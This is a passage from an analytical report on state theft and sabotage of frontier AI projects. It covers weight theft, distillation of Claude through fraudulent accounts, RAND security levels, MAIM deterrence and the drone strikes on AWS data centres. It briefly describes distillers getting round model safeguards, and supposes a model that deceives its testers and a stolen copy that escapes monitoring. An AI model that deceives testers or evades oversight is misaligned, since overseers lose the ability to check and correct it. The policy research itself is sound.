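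Technical secrets stay useful for longer than stolen models, because they can improve models that don't exist yet. A training method that halves the computing power a model needs is worth about as much as twice the chips. They are also hard to guard, since an employee who changes jobs still remembers them. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and taken details of how the company's technologies worked, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

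Outputs are the easiest of the four to obtain, because the company sells them. They mostly help with post-training, which refines how a model performs particular tasks. Pretraining, which comes earlier and builds the model's basic abilities, still takes a great deal of computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects barriers to distillation to slow China's intermediate releases first, and limits on computing power to have a major effect on its flagship models.

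Chips are the only one of the four that a thief has to move physically. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know so little about it. On the figures above, 140,000 chips would run about 7,000 copies of a stolen model. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation.

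Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in other countries, which involves no smuggling. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large rentals of this kind. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Beijing company Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A government with stolen weights would also be held back if it could not find enough chips at home.

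### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that connects them. All of this would be useful to someone building a data centre to train large models. The release lists no model weights among the stolen material.

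While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

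A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charge requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence and let the theft convictions stand. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He had finished copying the files to his account months earlier.

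Chhabria sentenced him in September to a year less a day in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies this. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI came from its own long investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

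The theft is about as well established as a theft of this kind can be, but the Chinese state's involvement remains an allegation that one court has rejected. The case also shows how much an insider can take. Ding worked at Google throughout the eleven months he spent copying the files and for more than half a year afterwards.

### Training on American models' answers

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes to them more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. The exchanges concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

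A second Anthropic report, in September, described much larger campaigns. The report attributed more than 151 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives the new figure for Moonshot.

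| Company | When | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

In the February figures, MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the traffic and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learned, because a developer that chose its questions well could get a good deal out of 150,000 answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for further training one of Alibaba's models. This case comes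 from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions. It matched network addresses, payment methods and account data, and traced some accounts to particular researchers. In some cases, other companies that saw the same activity confirmed its findings. Outsiders cannot check the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports American export controls on chips. It says the campaigns are a further reason to keep those controls.

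OpenAI made a similar complaint against DeepSeek on 12 February 2026, before Anthropic's first report, in a submission to the House Select Committee on China. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum on the subject. He alleged that foreign entities based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns, using proxy accounts and ways around the models' safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Exame reports that in September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agreement among these accusers makes the general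 claim more believable, although the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records.

When American officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Distillation is legal and common, and Anthropic accepts that laboratories routinely distil their own models. The complaint is about distilling someone else's model, through false accounts and against the terms of service. That is a serious breach of contract and perhaps fraud, but it is very different from breaking into a laboratory to copy the weights.

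People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot has said that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes.

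When American companies block distillation, the results partly test these claims. The Business Times' sources say better safeguards helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model and also slowed Moonshot. If so, distillation was saving both companies time, but it was not necessarily their main advantage. It is also hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the new limits on computing power.

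### Whether a state has stolen a frontier model

Neither these accusations nor Ding's conviction publicly confirms that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The best-known loss of weights did not involve a state. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no state has stolen an AI model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. The thief has no reason to announce the theft, and a company that discovers it has reasons to keep quiet, since the news would alarm customers and investors. An intelligence agency that learns of the theft may stay silent to protect its source, much as the United States kept the decoded cables that exposed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs secret until 1995.

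The lack of public reports of a theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that some state has stolen a frontier model. If a theft had only a 20% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower that belief to about 26%. If it had an 80% chance, the belief should fall to about 8%. Secret theft by a competent agency seems closer to the first case, so an observer should not change their mind much.

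An absence of public reports of theft is stronger evidence against the open use of stolen models than against their secret use. A state that sold access to a stolen leading model would risk exposure, because the copy would resemble the original in ways its developer could recognise. A state that used the model only inside its military or its own AI laboratories would leave much less evidence.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

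*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual scale for security against theft. It defines five levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
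| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

A government that believed a foreign AI project was about to end its independence would make stealing from that project a top priority, so the leading project would need SL5. Each step on the scale is large. A laboratory that could stop a gang of ten criminals might have little chance against a thousand professionals who can recruit its staff or tamper with its equipment before delivery. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states without government help.

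The companies' published policies set targets below SL5. When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its models in May 2025, it said the new standard should stop most criminals and other non-state attackers but did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That is close to SL3, with weaker protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended SL4 for AI that could fully automate AI research, but this recommendation is about future models and is little evidence of how secure the present ones are.

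Security may have improved since 2025, and Anthropic has rewritten the policy that contained its standard. But outsiders have to rely on the companies' own statements for most of this, because no independent body publishes ratings of their security. To learn how well the leader protects its weights, an outside state might have to try to steal them.

Barnett and Scher say deterrence by sabotage requires that a project be able to keep out criminals and terrorists but not foreign governments, which is roughly SL3 on this scale. A project that reached SL5 would protect its lead better but would make this kind of deterrence harder.

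### Profit or fear

The decision rule for outside states counts only what theft gains by making domination less likely. A thief may also make money from what it takes. If that profit is G, theft is worthwhile when

s × π × (K − L) + G > C.

If theft costs 2 and yields a profit of 3, it is worthwhile even when π is zero and the thief has no fear of domination. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how frightened an outsider is from its decision to steal.

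The known cases fit the profit motive better. Ding wanted to found a company. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, as a company would if it wanted a competitive next product. Chinese policy documents promote distillation as a way to give factories cheaper AI, but do not instruct anyone to copy American models.

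Moonshot's alleged methods are also hard to reconcile with a state plan. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own. One question, from a user Anthropic judged likely to belong to the Chinese military, was about a man whom cameras were tracking across Chengdu. A government that feared American dominance is unlikely to have chosen to send such material to an American company.

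Some features of these cases involve the state, but they don't suggest a fear of being governed from abroad. Ding sought government money, but start-ups in many countries apply for public funds. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, but a chatbot has to follow Chinese censorship rules to operate in China.

An order from political leaders to obtain a model's weights would be better evidence of such fear, especially if officials justified it by the danger of American control. A government that kept a stolen model off the market and used it to speed up its own secret AI programme would also be acting less like a business. Timing could also help distinguish the motives, because commercial theft should follow product launches, while frightened states should try hardest when they see signs of an intelligence explosion. Even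 these signs would leave some doubt, because intelligence agencies routinely steal useful technology. Fear of a rival's AGI also exists in the United States, where one proposal would have the country prepare to steal AGI from China.

A thief's motive affects what the leading project can do about theft. In the running example, with π at 0.3, better treatment for outsiders that raised L from 10 to 60 would cut the fear-driven gain from theft from 8.1 to 3.6. Adding a profit of 3 would bring the total gain to 6.6, still above the cost of 2. Promises to respect other countries' sovereignty would not stop a start-up from copying a better product, but closing accounts and prosecuting thieves might. Commercial theft can still serve a frightened state if its government later takes over what the companies have learned.

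### How theft weakens safety measures

A company that sells access to a dangerous model can train it to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that watch for misuse, close accounts, or withdraw the model. Someone who steals the weights escapes all of these controls except the trained refusals, and further training can remove those for far less than it cost to build the model. The stolen model could then help with cyberattacks or biological weapons that its maker had tried to prevent. If the thief published the weights, nobody could recall them.

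Distilled models raise a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic argues that they are unlikely to retain its safeguards, and Kratsios's memorandum says that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted by ASIS International. It is reasonable to expect safeguards to be lost, because the developer chooses which answers to train on and has little reason to collect refusals. However, the developer could add its own safeguards, and the distilled model may also lack some of the original's dangerous abilities.

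Theft of a model's weights could also spread a flaw that the leading project was still trying to fix. Suppose a laboratory suspects that its newest model deceives its testers, so it runs the model only on a closed network under constant monitoring. A government that stole the model might not know about the suspicion. It might immediately use the model for weapons work or AI research, because it stole the model to save time.

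The leader would then have less time for precautions. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader ahead by 0.2 chose a safety level of 0.4. If theft cut the lead to 0.05, its safety level would fall to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 90%. A laboratory that planned to spend three months of a seven-month lead on testing would face the same pressure to cut back on testing once it learned that a rival had its model.

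If the leading project never learned of the theft, it might complete the tests as planned. But it would be wrong about how much time it had, and someone else would already be running the model without the project's protections for the public.

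## Whether sabotage or a strike could stop a project

An outsider that can't steal the leading model may turn to sabotage or attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of such attacks is meant to create stability. The paper argues that a bid for superintelligence threatens other states even if the project loses control of its AI. If every government expects its rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds, none has much reason to start one.

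### How MAIM would work

An outside state would begin with espionage, to find out what its rival was building. If it saw a bid for dominance, it would covertly sabotage the project, for example by degrading the training of a model. If that failed, it would escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres or their power supply, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

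The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to wreck a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore argue that MAIM can work without some of the things MAD needs, since developers who expect sabotage have less reason to start a project even if they could never prove who the saboteur was. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which is an awkward model for deterrence between nuclear powers because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

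Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that great powers are already approaching this condition. To make it safer, they recommend that governments tell each other which projects would provoke them and how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. As Delaney points out, the prediction and the recommendation are separate claims. States might sabotage each other's AI projects even if doing so made everyone less safe.

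David Abecassis, a colleague of Barnett and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the scheme against general theories of deterrence in the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He argues that a threat works only if the rival cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line that the threatening state can monitor and explain. That state must also have both the means and the will to attack. The harm from the attack must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must act on that comparison. MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions.

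### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the chips, computing power and data centres outsiders can see are unreliable guides to progress, because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it built with much less infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

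An outsider could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage the project, which is really a national cloud-computing service. Even good spies could raise mostly false alarms if real bids are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 large projects are bids for dominance. Spies who recognise 90% of the real bids and mistake 10% of the other projects for bids would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 32% of their alarms would be correct.

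Even if every real bid would succeed, a 0.32 chance of domination is far too low to justify the missile strike in the earlier example, which required about 0.89. But covert sabotage that reduced the saboteur's payoff by 5 and had a 0.2 chance of preventing domination would have an expected benefit of 0.32 × 0.2 × 90 ≈ 5.8, slightly more than the loss. Poor information might therefore lead to a lot of sabotage against projects that threatened nobody.

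Monitoring can also cause conflict. A spy who can see how advanced a project is may also be able to steal its methods, so the project has good reason to treat all spying as theft. Arnold adds that a government might spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it needs inspections to detect.

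Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is a problem with any race to superintelligence, not with MAIM in particular. They consider security at most AI laboratories so lax that well-resourced states can already learn what they need. They suggest that checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres could later replace some of the spying. This reply is reasonable about the present, but it relies on lax security, which AI companies have strong reasons to fix.

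### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the path to superintelligence has no single, unmistakable event comparable to a nuclear launch. A leading project could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing, until rivals could no longer stop it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research that could produce an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs designing their successors. Abecassis objects that this line comes very late and has no clear threshold. AI takes over research gradually, and a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. A foreign government would know even less about a model's abilities than its developers, who can't reliably predict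 what their next model will be able to do and often improve a model's abilities after training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can deter even if its threshold is vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat against anything called "AGI" would be too vague to work, but they expect governments to clarify what they mean through regular talks. If talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably be more aggressive if it knew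 that none would.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. A state that attacks a power grid knows it is attacking something and gains nothing by coming close to the line, whereas an AI company earns money from every step towards it. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the rule would delay useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines, once governments can enforce them through inspections.

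### Many targets and many copies

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This was one of the main objections to MAIM in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage", a 2025 commentary he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Wildeford and Delaney add that a project could rebuild its data centres or continue its work elsewhere.

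MIRI finds similar limits to sabotage. Developers watch a model's performance closely while they train it, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. If they saved the model daily and discovered the damage after three weeks, they would lose about three weeks of training. Malicious software could damage the hardware instead, but AI chips come in several types and belong to different organisations, so it would probably reach only a fraction of its targets, as Stuxnet did. Operators who noticed an attack could also limit it by switching off the power.

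Strikes would do more damage, but a project could still use whatever survived. In the earlier comparison, a leader with a million H100 chips could run 50,000 copies of its model. If an attacker destroyed 80% of the chips, the leader could still run 10,000 copies, as long as one set of weights survived. A strike would disrupt the training of a new model more. A run that would have taken three months on all million chips would take at least 15 months on the remaining 200,000.

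Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise how exposed projects are today. Frontier training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that powerful states could interrupt it for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a project could otherwise spend on improving its AI. Delaney adds that an attacker might corrupt a model in a hidden way, or merely claim to have done so. The leader might then hesitate to trust its own AI with military tasks.

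Even reliable sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing AI. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state and trying costs 10. If the threat of sabotage lowers its chance of success from 60% to 30%, the state still gains 20 on average by trying and nothing by giving up. Sabotage would have to push the chance below 10% to make giving up the better choice.

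Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of attack can be useful even against a state determined to race. It could steer that state away from the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. Giving up the race also looks better if the other side agrees to stop, because the state no longer has to fear losing. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects. Abecassis thinks that without such a bargain, states would have to threaten broader attacks outside the AI industry, which would deter more strongly but be much harder to control.

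### Threatening a nuclear power

An attack on American data centres would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be more provocative than a cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. American leaders might also assume that China was bluffing, since, as Delaney recalls, it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

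Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that a vague threshold can deter. If it protects the American power grid from foreign hackers, it should also protect American data centres from a state trying to enforce MAIM. Rivals would therefore find it hard to use cyberattacks to restrain a leader that is good at deterring them.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder to make MAIM's threats believable, because a state that starts with minor sabotage shows its resolve without starting a war. They also expect attitudes to change. Most governments now regard AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous, but MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930 too. Once governments understood what superintelligence could do, they might treat a bid for it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence.

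The critics think it would be hard for governments to change their attitudes that much. For now, the least escalatory threats are the most believable. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, as Delaney observes, while strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are well outside accepted practice. But covert cyberattacks are also the easiest attacks for a project to recover from.

Russia might be more willing than China to escalate, because it has little hope of winning an AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja think states with weak AI programmes might even prefer preventive war if they could neither disrupt the leading project nor steal its model.

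### Whether there would be time to respond

Climbing an escalation ladder takes time. Suppose an outside government takes four weeks to recognise an intelligence recursion and three more to agree on a response. It then tries three milder measures, beginning with sabotage, and waits three weeks after each, so it launches a strike in week 16. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the strike comes well before it finishes. If the recursion takes eight weeks, the leader finishes one week after the first act of sabotage.

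Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for outsiders to find it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections. If it could happen faster, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier red line. An outsider that feared a fast recursion might also attack before it was sure one had begun. Arnold describes how this fear could lead each government to attack early because it expects the other to do the same.

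Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also object that the threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to hurry, because it may be able to block an attack once it has superintelligence. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both governments study each other's AI projects with growing suspicion.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps rather than a sudden leap, reach some fields long before others, and take years to produce military or economic advantages. No single advance would then let one country dominate the rest, or give others a clear reason to attack. So MAIM is most useful when progress is fast enough to frighten outsiders but slow enough for them to respond. Delaney thinks this is plausible if a recursion lasts months to years, but nobody knows how long one would last.

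### The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres

In 2026 a state attacked large data centres with drones, which provides some evidence about the physical damage such attacks can do. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). On 1 March drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby.

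Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power to the equipment. AWS told customers that firefighting also caused water damage (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

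404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services failed in the first hours. The businesses affected included banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026). AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans, which rely on other zones in the same region.

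Repairs were slow. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes several strikes on Amazon's sites during the war. On 30 April, two months after the first strike, Amazon said that the UAE region would need several more months to recover. AWS's status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Amazon suspended billing and advised customers to move to other regions, though heise online's *After drone attack* reports that some of their work still ran normally. The Dubai company Careem had moved its services elsewhere overnight, according to daily.dev.

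A few drones could therefore keep a modern data centre from operating fully for months, even when one of them only landed nearby. But a customer that could move its work to a distant region might be disrupted for only a night. A large training run would be harder to move than Careem's app was, because the developer would need many thousands of suitable chips at the new site. The developer could move a model's weights much more easily if it had a spare copy.

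Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop an AGI project. It hit commercial services in countries without nuclear weapons. It did not have to decide whether a rival's AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, or whether attacking the American mainland was worth the risk. The UAE and Bahrain are also much closer to Iran than most American data centres are to any hostile country. The attacks are better evidence of the risk of putting data centres abroad, where an opponent can damage an American company's equipment without striking the United States itself.

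### How long an attack might delay a project

An attacker might cause a brief interruption, delay a project by months, or prevent it from ever succeeding. The evidence for each kind of attack is uneven:

| Attack | Most plausible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Covert interference with training | Days or weeks each time, longer if repeated | MIRI's analysis; no well-documented case |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | From almost nothing to many months | Stuxnet, where estimates of the delay vary widely |
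| Strikes on a few data centres | Months at those sites, much less for work that can move | The attacks on AWS |
| Strikes on most data centres and their power supply | Many months, perhaps years | No comparable case |
| Cutting off new chips | Months or years of slower growth, little effect on chips already in use | Hendrycks and Khoja's judgement |

None of this evidence suggests that sabotage or a strike could stop a project permanently. Delaney mentions a more extreme possibility, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that could damage electronics across a continent and set AI back by years. It could also start a nuclear war, so it is a poor way to preserve a country's independence.

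An outsider that wanted a lasting delay would have to keep attacking or negotiate limits. Suppose it is seven months behind the leader, and repeated sabotage slows the leader to 70% of its normal speed. The outsider gains 0.3 months of progress each month, so it needs about 23 months to catch up. If the leader responds with equally effective sabotage, both sides slow down and the gap remains. Abecassis has seen roughly this in war games where players acted as the American and Chinese governments. They often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI without stopping it. He warns that these games are a small sample.

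Stealing the weights would close the gap faster. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as mild sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage without destroying anything.

Delaney's estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM would work against the United States, which is the product of three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

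By Delaney's own definitions, the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), because his second step already includes a delay of that length. He describes the 25% as the chance of such a delay, but it is the chance that the United States also backs down. The percentages are his personal judgements, and the steps depend on one another. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate fiercely.

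### Dispersal, burial and spare capacity

A leading project can spread its work across many sites so that no single strike does much damage. But training a model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Many sites may also be harder to guard against spies than one.

Burying a data centre protects it from missiles, but it still needs outside power and a way to remove a great deal of heat. The attacks in the Gulf suggest that power supplies may need as much protection as the buildings. Keeping spare capacity is often simpler than protecting a site. A project can store copies of its weights far apart and reserve chips elsewhere to take over important work, although each extra copy gives thieves another target.

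Resilience of this kind is central to the "AGI Rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026. They were inspired by the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and they expect that making the AI industry harder to disrupt would help deter conflict. The strategy is meant to keep American leaders' options open whatever course progress towards AGI takes, and does not try to slow that progress.

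Mazarr recommends something similar, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI progress, improve their intelligence on it, and keep up in AI. They would also disperse, hide and protect their AI facilities, and prepare the rest of society to function during an attack. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, while MAIM requires both sides to remain open to attack.

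### Why protection can look like a bid for dominance

Mazarr's comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out an important difference. A missile submarine that survives an attack lets its owner retaliate, but not conquer anyone. If superintelligence allowed its owner to dominate other states, a protected AGI project would be much more threatening than a submarine. It would be more like a reliable missile shield, which protects its owner and weakens everyone else's ability to resist. If domination is unlikely, as Mazarr expects, protecting AI facilities is much less alarming.

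An outsider may be unable to tell why the leader is protecting its data centres. The decision rule shows how this could make an attack more attractive. Suppose an attack costs the outsider 15 and has a 0.5 chance of preventing domination. Better protection would reduce that chance to 0.4, but the outsider takes the new construction as a sign that the leader is preparing to dominate:

| Situation | Chance of domination | Chance the attack prevents it | Gain from attack | After cost of 15 |
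|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| During construction, outsider more afraid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| After construction, outsider more afraid | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| After construction, outsider no more afraid | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10.8 | −4.2 |

The danger is greatest during construction, when the outsider is already more afraid but the new defences don't yet work. Even the finished defences don't remove the reason to attack, which would require cutting an attack's chance of success below about 0.33 if the outsider's fear is at 0.5. Weak, conspicuous defences could therefore be worse than none. Strong defences would be safer if the leader built them early, before anyone expected AGI soon.

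Protecting a project can also leave outsiders with only more violent ways to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks could deter them, which would be dangerously unstable. According to Delaney, people who want MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest security, so that rivals can watch projects and disrupt them without killing many people. Delaney says those who would rather see the United States win the race should protect its data centres and promise severe retaliation.

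Public threats of retaliation have a similar drawback. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that officially naming AI facilities as strategic targets could advertise how valuable and vulnerable they are. It recommends careful public messaging, and aims to make attacks fewer and less severe rather than deter every one.

Some kinds of protection should alarm outsiders less than others. A country that makes its hospitals, power grid and banks more resilient to cyberattack becomes safer without bringing its AGI project any closer to success. The project itself is the hardest to protect without alarming outsiders, because security measures that keep out saboteurs also keep out anyone trying to check what it is doing.

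## What policy exercises and public statements reveal

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI. RAND has run a series of short exercises in which American players faced versions of that decision, and analysts and newspapers in the United States and China have argued publicly about what their governments should do.

### What players did when China raced for AGI

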